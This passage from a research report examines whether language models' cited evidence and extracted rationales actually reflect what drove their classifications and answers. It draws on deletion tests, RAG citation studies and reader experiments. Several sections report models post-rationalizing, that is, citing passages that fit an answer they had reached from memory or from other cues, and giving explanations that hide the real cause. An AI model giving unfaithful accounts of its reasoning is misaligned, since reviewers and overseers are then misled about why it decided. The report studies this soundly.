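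On English sentences from film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. It was lower on news articles that the models searched for signs of forced labor. For excessive overtime, which has telltale words such as "hours" and "day", kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.48. For abuse of vulnerable workers, which an article may only imply, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.17. The articles averaged 945 tokens, compared with 21 for the film-review sentences, so length may also have lowered kappa.

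Agreement was also low on claims about climate change, at 0.12 to 0.24, but people found this task hard as well. Three annotators who marked the same Wikipedia extracts reached an average kappa of only 0.36 with one another. Some claims were too vague to check properly, such as one that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or starting date given.

Brandl and Eberle scored only items that the models had classified correctly, so their results don't show what evidence accompanies wrong labels. They do show that a rationale can differ from people's choices and still be faithful. Overall, masking the words the model had selected affected its prediction at least as strongly as masking the words people had selected. People and models may need different words to reach the same label.

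*Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* compares more models with human annotators, on 186 claims in Czech and Slovak. Two people independently highlighted the shortest passages that supported each claim, and the agreement between their selections averaged a token F1 of only 48 out of 100. The two best models scored 55 and 56 against one of the two people's selections. A model can therefore agree with one person more closely than another person does, and a score of 56 doesn't mean that 44% of the model's evidence was bad.

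However, the scores leave out invalid responses, and some models gave many of them. Mixtral had the most, at 61.8%. Responses were often invalid because the models failed to copy passages exactly, a mistake the annotators couldn't make because they highlighted the text directly. If harder claims produced more invalid responses, the scores are too high.

### When several sets of evidence would do

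A common objection to all these scores is that a text often contains several good reasons for the same label, while annotators mark only one. Suppose the hotel review had a sixth sentence, "I will never stay here again." A model that cited only that sentence would have a good reason for the label "negative", but its evidence F1 would be 0 if the annotator had marked only sentence 4.

DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in some of the documents, which gives some idea of how much ordinary marking leaves out. The marked share of the text rose from 7.45% to 19.10% in film reviews and from 1.38% to 4.47% in Evidence Inference. If the ordinary marks are part of the fuller ones and the documents are comparable, a model that selected exactly the full evidence would have an F1 of only 0.56 on the film reviews and 0.47 on Evidence Inference when scored against the ordinary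 marks. Full marking is slow, taking medical professionals an average of 31 minutes per document for Evidence Inference.

The BoolQ error analysis also supports the objection, since 44% of the imperfect FiD-Ex citations were adequate despite omitting some or all of the marked sentences. Elbakian and Carton found further support by deleting the marked evidence from the text. For 369 items across the five datasets, GPT-4 had failed to find most of the marked evidence. With that evidence deleted, it still chose the right label for 237 of them (64%). Elbakian and Carton conclude that these texts usually contained other usable evidence.

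That figure is better read as an upper limit, because a model can be right half the time by chance on a task with two labels, and it may label a health claim correctly using information from its training. Across all items, GPT-4's accuracy without the marked evidence was between 53% and 72%, depending on the dataset.

The objection makes a low score for a single model hard to interpret. It matters less when researchers compare two versions of a model against the same marks, as in the FiD-Ex experiment, because the marks have the same gaps for both. It also doesn't justify a wrong label, since a text with several good reasons for the right label may contain none for the wrong one.

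Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting several sets of marks and scoring each explanation against the set it matches best, as the Czech and Slovak study did in part of its analysis. If annotators mark every relevant sentence, precision fairly tests whether each cited sentence is relevant. Recall is then less useful, because a short explanation shouldn't have to include every good reason in the text.

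A more direct approach is to ask someone whether the cited passages are enough to justify the label. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested whether language models could make this judgment for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models judged whether extracts from 30 documents were sufficient and supported the outcome, and the researchers compared their answers with a legal expert's. Agreement on sufficiency was mostly only fair (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and the sample was too small to make that figure reliable. The models also often disagreed about the same document. For now, people still need to make these judgments, and they should judge the citation against the label that the model gave. Otherwise they may approve a citation that supports the correct answer but contradicts the model's, as in the airplane mode example.

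## Experiments that delete the cited sentences

To test whether a model relied on the sentences it cited, researchers delete them, run the model again and check whether its prediction changes. Searching for the cited text or comparing it with human marks can't show this. If the air-conditioning complaint led the classifier to call the Marlow review negative, deleting the complaint should lower the classifier's confidence in that label.

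### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers usually report two scores that go back to ERASER. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, defines them as

comp(r) = average of |f(x) − f(x∖r)|

suff(r) = average of |f(x) − f(r)|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for the text x, for example the probability of a label. The cited passages are r, and x∖r is the text without them. Comprehensiveness is the change in the prediction when the cited passages are removed, so a faithful rationale should score high. Sufficiency is the change when only the cited passages are kept. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the cited passages alone lead to nearly the same prediction.

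The table gives invented probabilities of the label "negative" for two classifiers. Both cite sentence 4 of the hotel review, which contains the complaint, but only the first relies on it. The second relies on the hotel's name, which appears in sentence 1.

| Text the classifier reads | Relies on the complaint | Relies on the name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All but sentence 4 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
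| Only sentence 4 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| All but sentence 1 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

For the first classifier, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. For the second, they are 0.03 and 0.35. Because both classifiers give the same label and citation, only the deletion experiments show that the second citation is unfaithful.

A comprehensiveness score means little on its own, because deleting any text can shift a prediction, and deleting more text tends to shift it further. Shen therefore deletes the same number of random passages, of similar length, and divides the change from deleting the cited text by the change from deleting the random text. If the random passage here were sentence 1, the ratio would be 0.50/0.02 = 25 for the first classifier and 0.03/0.45, or about 0.07, for the second. A ratio of 1 means that the citation did no better than a random one. A model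 that cites the whole text would also get a ratio of 1, since a random selection of the same length would be the whole text too.

### Early tests of language models

In 2024, several groups applied this idea to words that language models had cited as reasons for their own classifications. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to list the words they needed to classify a text. They then replaced those words with a redaction mark and asked for the label again in a new session, where the model could also answer "unknown". They counted the explanation as faithful if the model could no longer classify the text.

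The results varied with the model, the task and the form of the explanation. On film reviews, word lists worked best for Mistral, while Falcon 40B did best when it wrote the redacted text itself. For the largest Llama 2 model, word lists were faithful on only two of the four tasks. Madsen and colleagues discarded every item that a model had classified wrongly, so their results don't cover explanations of wrong classifications, which a reviewer would most want to question.

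Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, tested three small models on 200 food-recall notices and 200 film-review snippets, masking a fifth of the text at a time. If an explanation is faithful, the label should change early when the words it marks as most important are masked first, and late when they are masked last. On the recall notices, masking the important words first did change labels early, but masking the unimportant words first left the label unchanged only for Llama 3.

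The most useful result for designing such a test came from masking every word. Gemma 2B, the smallest model, labeled all the blank recall notices "biological", the most common hazard, so its answer never changed for the 30% of notices it had already labeled that way. Llama 3's output included a note that the text was missing for 83% of the recall notices but only 19% of the reviews. An unchanged label can therefore be a default guess, so it doesn't show where the original label came from.

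Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, suspected that low accuracy had obscured the earlier results. Some of their models did little better than chance before further training, and a model that gives nearly every text the same label will keep doing so no matter which words are masked. They kept the misclassified items and also trained the open models on the tasks. They concluded that the words a model chose when asked were less faithful than words identified from its internal calculations, such as its gradients. However, developers can't easily get gradients from a commercial model, so they often have to rely on the rationales it gives when asked.

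These studies used older models and mostly tested single words. More recent experiments delete whole sentences or passages, which are closer to the selected sentences a reader sees.

### Predictions about clinical trials

In a single-author preprint, Shen tested deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra on clinical trial protocols, the documents that describe a trial before it begins. In one task, the models estimated the probability that a trial would end early. In the other, they estimated how many participants it would enroll. Each task used 250 protocols, and for each one the models had to support their prediction with up to five verbatim quotations. Shen then deleted the lines or sentences that contained the quotations and submitted the protocol again.

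For comparison, Shen ran the same test on a probe, a simple statistical model that detects named concepts in a protocol, such as a restriction to certain tumor stages, and adds up their fixed weights. Its explanation lists the five concepts with the largest weights and a passage for each. This explanation is correct by construction, although incomplete, so the probe shows what result the test gives for a rationale known to be faithful.

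In the table, changes for early ending are in probability, and changes for enrollment are in the natural logarithm of the estimate.

| Task and model | Change, cited passages deleted | Change, random passages deleted | Ratio | Same answer without cited passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ending: probe | 0.133 | 0.051 | 2.6 | 0% |
| Early ending: deepseek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 1.4 | 37% |
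| Early ending: GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Enrollment: probe | 0.346 | 0.187 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Enrollment: deepseek-v4-flash | 0.512 | 0.282 | 1.8 | 9% |
| Enrollment: GPT-5.6-terra | 0.442 | 0.244 | 1.8 | 25% |

When predicting early ending, deepseek-v4-flash gave the same probability for 37% of the protocols after all the evidence it had cited was deleted. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because the model answered only in multiples of five percentage points, so a shift from 62% to 61% would not have shown up. Comparing the deletion of cited passages with the deletion of random ones is more informative. Where the two deletions had different effects, deleting GPT-5.6-terra's citations had the larger effect in only 57% of cases, close to the 50% expected if the citations were arbitrary.

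The citations were not close to sufficient either. When deepseek-v4-flash read only the passages it had quoted, its probability changed by 0.226 on average, compared with 0.275 for random passages.

The rationales did much better on enrollment, where both language models scored about as well as the probe. A change of 0.512 in the logarithm multiplies or divides the estimate by about 1.7, compared with 1.3 for random passages. Shen doesn't explain the difference between the tasks. It may arise because a protocol often contains a few passages that bear directly on the trial's size, such as a title containing the word "feasibility", whereas a trial may end early for reasons that no protocol mentions. Both models were also only modestly better than chance at predicting early ending, with balanced accuracies of 61% and 63%, so there may have been few real reasons for their rationales to cite.

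The low ratios may also partly reflect noise. Shen counts changes in either direction, so slight variation in a model's answers between runs adds to both columns and pulls the ratio toward 1. Submitting the unedited protocol twice would have measured this variation. The random passages were also 11–20% shorter than the cited ones, which creates a smaller bias in the opposite direction.

### Removing evidence round by round

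The closest test of sentence selection comes from fact-checking. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and a list of numbered sentences. The models classified the sentences as supporting the claim, refuting it or not containing enough information, and listed the numbers of the sentences they had used. A program deleted those sentences and repeated the question, for four further rounds. A model that relies on the sentences it cites should switch to "not enough information" once they are gone.

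Deng and colleagues report the share of a model's original accuracy that each deletion removes. The table shows their scores for FEVER, where the sentences come from Wikipedia, converted back into the percentage of claims that still received the original correct label.

| Model | All sentences | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
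| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 |

Llama still gave the correct verdict on 47% of claims after its cited sentences were deleted. In the paper's example, a model supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London and cites the sentence containing that information. After that sentence is deleted, the model gives the same verdict but cites an unrelated sentence or none. In later rounds, models often cited sentence numbers that didn't exist. A range check would remove these numbers from the display but wouldn't change the verdict.

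Deng and colleagues attribute the persistence of correct labels to facts that the models remember from training, but the comparison between datasets suggests that this is only part of the explanation. On SciFact's research abstracts, GPT-4o-mini kept the correct label for 31% of claims after one round of deletion but for less than 1% after four. If it had been answering from memory, further deletions should have made little difference. Other sentences in the abstract probably also supported the label until later rounds removed them. On FEVER, 19% of claims kept the correct label after four rounds. Memory is a better explanation for this result, because Wikipedia facts are widely repeated and all the models were probably trained on them.

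The researchers also compared Llama's internal state at each round with its state when it received the claim without any sentences. As they removed sentences, Llama's state moved toward this no-sentence state, which they take as a sign that it was falling back on memory. But removing sentences also makes the input more like one with none, so some movement is to be expected whether or not Llama was relying on memory.

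### Training a model to need its evidence

To make verdicts depend on evidence, Deng and colleagues developed a training method called REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning). Each training claim appears twice, once with all its sentences and once without the ones that settle it. Training minimizes

L = −log P(l\*, E\* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S∖E\*)

where c is the claim, S the set of sentences, E\* the evidence and l\* the correct label. The first term rewards the correct label and citations when the evidence is present. The second rewards the answer "not enough information" (NEI), with no citations, when it is missing.

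This only works if E\* contains all the relevant evidence. Otherwise the second term penalizes the model for giving a verdict that the remaining sentences still justify. Since FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence rather than all of it, the researchers had three other language models look for more and added the sentences that most of them chose. Without this step, the trained model abstained just as reliably but found far less of the evidence on other datasets, with a recall of 42% instead of 73% on SciFact.

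The next table compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, both trained only on FEVER. The standard version learned from complete evidence alone.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard → REAL | Accuracy lost after one deletion, standard → REAL |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.2% → 95.7% | 11% → 99% |
| SciFact | 90.0% → 89.4% | 10% → 92% |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.5% → 74.9% | 4% → 96% |
| Check-COVID | 87.9% → 88.9% | 9% → 93% |

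The last column shows how much of the original accuracy was lost when the cited sentences were deleted, so a higher figure means the verdicts depended more on those sentences. REAL has a very large effect, which carries over to claims about medicine and the climate that the model never saw in training. High accuracy does not guarantee that a model relies on the sentences it cites. The standard model was the most accurate on FEVER, but its verdicts depended least on its cited sentences.

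The comparison exaggerates the weakness of standard training, though. The researchers left out all claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so the standard model never saw that answer in training and may have stopped using it. A model that always chooses between "supports" and "refutes" can't pass this test, even if it bases its answers on the evidence. But guessing between those two labels would be right about half the time, and the model was still right for 86% of FEVER claims, so it must have drawn on its memory, the wording of the claim or the sentences that remained.

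REAL also trains the model in the same behavior that the test scores, so the test can't show whether the model has learned anything more general about reporting its reasons. It lowers accuracy on Climate-FEVER by almost ten points. Every claim in the evaluation had a verdict, so a cautious "not enough information" always counted as an error. Some of those errors may be reasonable, since Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences from several articles. The tradeoff could be worthwhile for an operator who would rather send a doubtful case to a person than have the model guess.

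### Citations chosen to fit an answer

A language model can produce an answer from what it learned in training and then find a passage to cite for it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. The paper studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software retrieves documents for a question and a language model answers from them with citations. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but it is unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer without the document. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

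Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation more strictly than this report has so far. The cited document must be among those the model received, and it must both support the statement and have influenced it. They derive two tests from this definition. First, changing the relevant information in a cited document should change the answer or how the model reaches it. Deletion experiments rely on the same reasoning. Second, adding irrelevant material should not change which document the model cites.

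They ran the second test on Command R+, a model built for answering with citations. After the model answered a question, they copied a short phrase from its answer, typically two to four tokens, into a document it had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. These rates don't show how often the phrase caused the citation, because the study didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same document without it.

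Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with that control. They planted four words from a sentence written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

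The attributable rate is the share of cases in which the model cites the altered passage, minus the share in which it cites the same passage without the planted words. The table shows results for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that Wallat and colleagues also used.

| Where the words were planted | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Attributable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage that the model had not cited | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0 points |
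| Passage from an unrelated question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 10.8 points |
| Passage cited for another sentence, counting any citation | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points |
| The same, counting citations for the matching sentence only | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 13.0 points |

The raw rate in the third row is a misleading measure of post-rationalization. The model cited the altered passage in 84% of cases, but the rate without planting was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model was already citing for something else. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, they found an effect of 13 points.

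In the first row, the control changes nothing, because removing the four words restores the original input, and the researchers had selected a passage that the model didn't cite for that sentence. The control therefore can't explain why Wallat and colleagues found 57% in a similar setting and Khan and Bhuyan only 14%. The two studies differ in model, prompt and method of counting, and any of these could explain the difference. The rate also varied with the material, at 9.1% and 14.8% on two other collections based on Wikipedia and 2.9% on one that used web pages.

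Khan and Bhuyan summarize their result as roughly one citation in seven being unfaithful, but their experiment only measures how readily a citation moves to planted words that match the claim. When a citation moves, the new one is suspect, but the original may have been faithful. A model could also answer from memory and still cite the best passage every time, and planting words would never reveal it. Khan and Bhuyan concede that the model may just be following instructions, since the altered passage now contains the words of the claim, but they didn't check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation applies.

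### Rewarding correct answers

Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, where software rewards a model if its final answer matches a reference. This training might also teach a model to use its sources, and so to cite them more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model, so they could subtract the original model's attributable rate from each agent's.

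None of the three improved detectably on any of the four collections. On Natural Questions, their rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original model. The only statistically significant difference was an increase from 2.9% to 5.9% for R-Search on the web pages. The three probably did not improve because the reward depends on the answer, so an agent is not penalized for citing the wrong passage.

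The study could have missed a modest benefit. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points, which on Natural Questions would have meant halving the rate. It also gave every model the same five passages instead of letting the agents search, so that differences in retrieval wouldn't affect the comparison. The agents may behave differently when they search for themselves. Search-R1 declined to answer up to 52% of the questions in a collection, and citing may have been hardest on the questions it skipped.

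Training on labels alone creates the same incentive for classifiers, because it doesn't reward them for citing the sentences they relied on. In the contract experiment described earlier, such training made Qwen3.5-9B quote more accurately, but a model can copy a sentence accurately without relying on it. The rates don't carry over, because a classifier can't have memorized the label of a review written yesterday, although it can have learned a bias about the hotel. Planting is also harder to interpret. If a researcher adds "rattled all night" to the sentence about the station, that sentence now contains a complaint, so a model that cites it has found new evidence. Planting suits fact-checking better, because adding a few words of the claim to an irrelevant sentence doesn't make the claim any truer.

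### When the test itself misleads

A prediction can stay the same after a deletion because the remaining text contains other evidence for it. For example, a classifier might rely on two complaints, cite only one, and keep its label when that one is deleted. This often seemed to happen when Elbakian and Carton deleted the evidence that humans had marked.

Shen's probe shows how much this can distort the scores. Its explanations are correct by construction, yet deleting the cited passages had only 2.6 times the effect of deleting random ones. Shen points out that 42% of the cited concepts also occurred elsewhere in the protocol. Deleting a passage also removes every concept in it, and these may have opposite effects on the prediction. In one protocol, the same sentence about chemotherapy counted both for and against an early ending. For 21% of the protocols, the probe's prediction moved in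 the wrong direction after the deletion. The ratio of 1.4 for deepseek-v4-flash is therefore weak, but it should be compared with 2.6 rather than with a perfect score.

Repeated deletion deals with redundancy, as the SciFact results show, but only while the model keeps citing real sentences. If it cites nothing, or only sentence numbers that don't exist, the program has nothing to delete. A researcher could then have other models or people identify the remaining evidence, as Deng and colleagues did for their training data, and delete that too. Running the model on no text also helps. If it still labels the review negative, that is its default answer, and no deletion could have changed it.

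Conversely, a prediction may change only because a text with gaps is unlike what the model normally reads. Deleting whole sentences disrupts the text less than masking words, but it can leave a pronoun without its noun. If the program keeps the original numbering, a jump from 3 to 5 also reveals that a sentence is missing, and a model trained like REAL could learn to abstain whenever the numbering skips. Renumbering the remaining sentences avoids this.

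Madsen and colleagues tried to answer the objection by having the model redact the text itself, assuming that its own output would not be unusual input for it. For the largest Llama 2 model, the results closely matched those from redaction by a program, and they concluded that the redaction marks did not distort the results. The argument is weak, because both versions contain the same marks and could be equally unusual as input.

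Random deletion is a better answer, since it leaves similar gaps in the text. So is replacing the cited sentence with a neutral one from another document, which leaves no gap. Khan and Bhuyan made this kind of swap by inserting passages from unrelated questions. Without planted words, the models cited those passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so at least in that setting the swap itself rarely attracted a citation. REAL makes incomplete texts familiar through training, but this produces a different model, so it can't be used to test an existing one. In a select-then-predict model, the sentences have to be deleted before the selector reads the text, because the classifier never receives the unselected part.

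Even a model that passes may only be good at predicting what a person would cite. In experiments by Randl and colleagues, passages marked by people did about as well in the masking test as the models' own extracts, though people have no access to a model's calculations. The researchers suspect that the models' extracts pass because they imitate human judgment. Imitation would fail when a model relies on evidence that a person wouldn't, such as the hotel's name. Researchers could test this by training a classifier on reviews in which nearly every stay at the Marlow went badly. After confirming that swapping the hotel's name changes the label, they could count how often the classifier cites the sentence containing the name.

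## What readers gain and lose when explanations are only extracts

Deletion experiments require running the model repeatedly. A moderator or doctor usually has only the text, the label and the explanation, and must decide from these whether to accept the label. Extracts and free-text explanations help with this decision in different ways.

The best argument for free text is that it can explain why the evidence leads to the label. Siegel and colleagues studied free-text explanations partly because they find extracts "highly restrictive in what they can communicate". They also hope people could scan these explanations for signs of racial bias or deception, which an extract would reveal only indirectly.

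The best argument for extracts is that readers can check them without trusting the model's wording. With free text, readers must work out which parts of the source the explanation refers to and whether it describes them correctly. They can easily miss errors, as all five of the students did with the false statement about Garo.

### What a bare sentence can't express

An extract can't supply a premise that the text leaves out. Suppose a program labels a doctor's note "bleeding risk" and cites the sentence "She takes warfarin and started ibuprofen last week." The two drugs together make bleeding more likely, but the note's author left this out, expecting any doctor to know it. The sentence therefore explains the label to a doctor but may not explain it to a patient. A free-text explanation could add the missing premise. The patient would still have to trust it or look it up, but would know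 what to look up.

Some labels mean that something is missing from the text, which no single sentence can prove. ContractNLI, for example, has a label for statements that a contract doesn't mention. Suppose the statement is that the recipient may share confidential information with consultants, and the contract never mentions consultants. The model could cite the clause about employees as the closest match, but readers would still have to check the rest of the contract to confirm that no other clause covers consultants.

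Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a similar point about mazes. A path drawn to the exit proves that there is a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. A free-text explanation can state that the contract allows sharing with employees but never mentions consultants. This tells the reader what to search for, though they still have to search the contract to verify it.

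Researchers often leave labels such as "not enough information" out of their tests, as Deng and colleagues did. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* also excludes the FEVER claims with this label, because they have no marked evidence for a model to find.

Finally, a label may depend on the tone of a whole text. Imagine a hotel review: "The room had four walls. The shower produced water. The receptionist was awake when we arrived." Each sentence is neutral or mildly favorable, but the review is scathing because it praises the hotel only for the bare minimum. If a classifier labeled it negative and cited only the sentence about the shower, the label would look like a mistake. Citing all three sentences would just repeat the review. A free-text explanation could include the missing reason, which is that the guest is mocking the hotel.

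A model that can express the real reason won't necessarily do so. Siegel and colleagues refined the word-insertion test described earlier. They measured whether explanations were more likely to mention inserted words that changed the model's predicted probabilities more. For the largest Llama 2 model, now several generations old, the correlation between a word's effect and its mention ranged from 0.04 to 0.41 across three tasks and two prompt formats. It was lowest for common-sense questions, where the explanations repeated much of the input and so mentioned most inserted words regardless of their effect.

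### Usefulness against ease of checking

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured what readers gain and lose as text moves away from its sources. They studied answers to questions, not explanations of labels. They defined five types of answer, from plain source passages to free text, and also tested two systems that don't write from a fixed set of quotations.

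| Answer | What the reader gets | Average words | Sentences fully supported by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Source passages of about 1,000 characters | 236 | All, by design |
| Quoted | Exact quotations with a few linking words | 57 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | The same information, reworded | 60 | 89% |
| Entailed | Only what follows from the quotations | 33 | 85% |
| Abstractive | Free text that may add uncited claims | 38 | 76% |
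| GPT-4 with later citations | Free text, with sources found afterwards | 34 | 43% |
| Google Gemini | Free text from a commercial service in 2024 | 48 | 17% |

The percentages come from the paper's counts of unsupported sentences. The paper's own figure for Gemini is 15%, which excludes sentences that need no citation.

GPT-4 wrote each quoted answer from source passages, then rewrote that answer in paraphrased, entailed and abstractive forms. The 480 questions came from four sets: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several sources, and medical questions.

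Thirty-one crowdworkers who had passed a screening test rated each answer's fluency and usefulness on three-point scales. They then judged whether each citation supported at least one claim in its sentence, and whether the citations together supported everything the sentence claimed. The researchers called the second measure coverage and timed how long workers took to judge it. To allow for differences in reading speed, the researchers divided each worker's times by that worker's average for quoted sentences. No worker checked citations for the same question in more than one form.

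People rated GPT-4 answers with citations added afterward over 200% more useful than extractive answers, but coverage was over 50% lower. Sentences from those GPT-4 answers took three times as long to check as quoted sentences. Just rewording the quotations increased checking time by over 40%.

The first figure presumably refers to rescaled ratings and doesn't mean that people found the answers three times as useful, since an average on a scale from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%. The workers rated how useful an answer seemed, without checking whether it was correct.

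Much of the fall in coverage seems to come from looking for evidence after writing the answer, more than from rewording. Coverage declined gradually from 90% to 76% in the answers based on quotations, partly by design, because abstractive answers may add uncited claims. It fell to 43% when software had to find sources for an answer that GPT-4 had already written.

Extracts should lose less usefulness in classification than they did in this question-answering study. When a question needed several sources, 53% of the quoted answers with low usefulness ratings gave the premises without the conclusion. For example, an answer about whether the directors of two films came from the same country quoted that one was Argentine and the other British, but never added "No". In classification, the label supplies that conclusion. The extractive answers were also much longer than the one or two sentences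 that a classifier might cite. The time saved in checking is more likely to carry over, because readers in both settings have to compare a statement with its evidence.

### Genuine sentences that mislead

Quotations are easier to check, but a reader who sees only the quoted words can miss context that changes their meaning. This was rare in the quoted answers that Worledge and colleagues sampled. Only three of 1,383 citations failed to support any claim in their sentence, and in all three the quotation was out of context. One of these quotations came from a web page on the Indian constitution and was used to show that the right to property is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The statement is true, but the page did not assert it, because it was one of the options students had to judge in a multiple-choice exam question.

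The problem is more common when a program combines several extracted sentences. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) examined 1,600 news summaries produced by 16 systems that copy sentences or parts of sentences unchanged. They call a summary "unfaithful" if it misrepresents its source or could mislead a reader, not if it misstates how a model reached a decision.

One article reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest and that they leave thousands of pounds of trash. It then uses the words "That's why" to introduce an Indian army team's plan to collect some of the trash. A summary kept the first and last points but dropped the one about climbers leaving trash, so the team seems to be going because most climbers fail.

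Four annotators, two of them authors of the paper, found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. Some summaries had several.

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "that" or "he" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Such a word has no clear reference | 15.4% |
| A connection between passages is false | 1.1% |
| A passage lacks the context it depends on | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

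The most common problems in the extracts are confusing rather than false, although the two methods look similar when compared with earlier studies cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which 30% to 42% of free-text summaries had errors. Wrong references and false connections, the two problems that make a summary state something its source doesn't, affected at most 5% of the summaries. Judging whether a summary is misleading in some other way is subjective. At least one annotator put 149 summaries in this category, but both agreed on only 79.

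Citing a single sentence can't create a false connection between extracts, but it can leave out a qualification. Suppose the complaint about the air conditioning in the hotel review were followed by "That was in 2019, and this year everything was perfect." A classifier that overlooked the second sentence could label the review negative and cite the complaint. The label would be wrong, even though the cited sentence is genuine, seems to support the label, and may well be what the model relied on.

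Printing the sentences before and after the citation would expose this mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' study, summaries made of an article's first three sentences had the fewest problems, probably because neighboring sentences usually supply each other's context. An automatic warning is less dependable. Their program for detecting wrong references flagged 32 summaries, 28 of them correctly, but missed more than half of the wrong references that people had found.

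### Letting readers decide when to stop

Extra context takes time to read, and a system can't predict how much each reader needs. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* proposes ranking all the sentences so that readers see enough evidence as early as possible and can stop when they are satisfied.

The paper scores a ranking by

score = 1 / (k − k\* + 1)

where k is the number of sentences a reader must go through before having enough evidence, and k\* is the smallest number that could be enough. For example, one claim is that the album *Telos* is by a band formed in New York City. One sentence identifies the band as Forevermore, and another places its formation in Indianapolis. A reader needs both to refute the claim, so k\* is 2. If an unnecessary sentence comes between them, k is 3 and the score is 1/2.

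When GPT-4o chose one sentence at a time, its average score was 0.94 for claims that needed one sentence, 0.73 for those that needed two and 0.51 for those that needed more. Extracts are therefore least efficient when the evidence is spread across several sentences, which is also when readers would benefit most from a written explanation of how those sentences fit together.

In one experiment, five computer science students judged 100 claims with each of two methods. With ranking, they revealed one sentence at a time and stopped when they wanted, while ordinary selection showed them a fixed set of sentences.

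| Result | Ranked sentences | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decision | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Most of the difference came from undecided cases, because the fixed sets often lacked a sentence that the students needed. The students may therefore have benefited from being able to see more evidence, with the ranking mainly saving them time. A system that selects only a few sentences could offer much the same benefit with a button that shows more. The students judged claims without seeing a model's label, so the experiment doesn't show whether ranking would help them reject a wrong label.

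### Whether readers catch wrong labels

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify the answer. They compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and looked for cases in which a person working with an AI system did better than either alone. Explanations clearly helped in only five of the 29, and they judged that only those five explanations allowed people to verify the answer. They made these judgments themselves, knowing the results, which weakens the evidence for their theory.

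Five of the 29 results concern highlighted text, in tasks such as detecting toxic comments, fake reviews and fraud. In four, the person and the system together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In the fifth, which involved judging whether reviews were positive, they did. But they did just as well when the system showed only its label and confidence. These highlights usually marked the words that had influenced a model. Sentences chosen to justify a label might work better.

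Fok and Weld explain the pattern with two examples. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. In the other example, a system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the stunning special effects. The reviewer did write that sentence, but goes on to criticize the characters and call the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to discover the mistake, so the highlight saves no time.

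Like Elbakian and Carton, they argue that an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help someone check a single decision. The sentence about Ulm proves the answer even if the model memorized the answer.

A newer experiment, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), compares extracts with free text more directly. Participants saw details, such as a study's location or main finding, that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were plausible errors that the researchers had asked the model to produce. Participants judged each detail using the full article, three paragraphs from it, or an explanation written by a language model.

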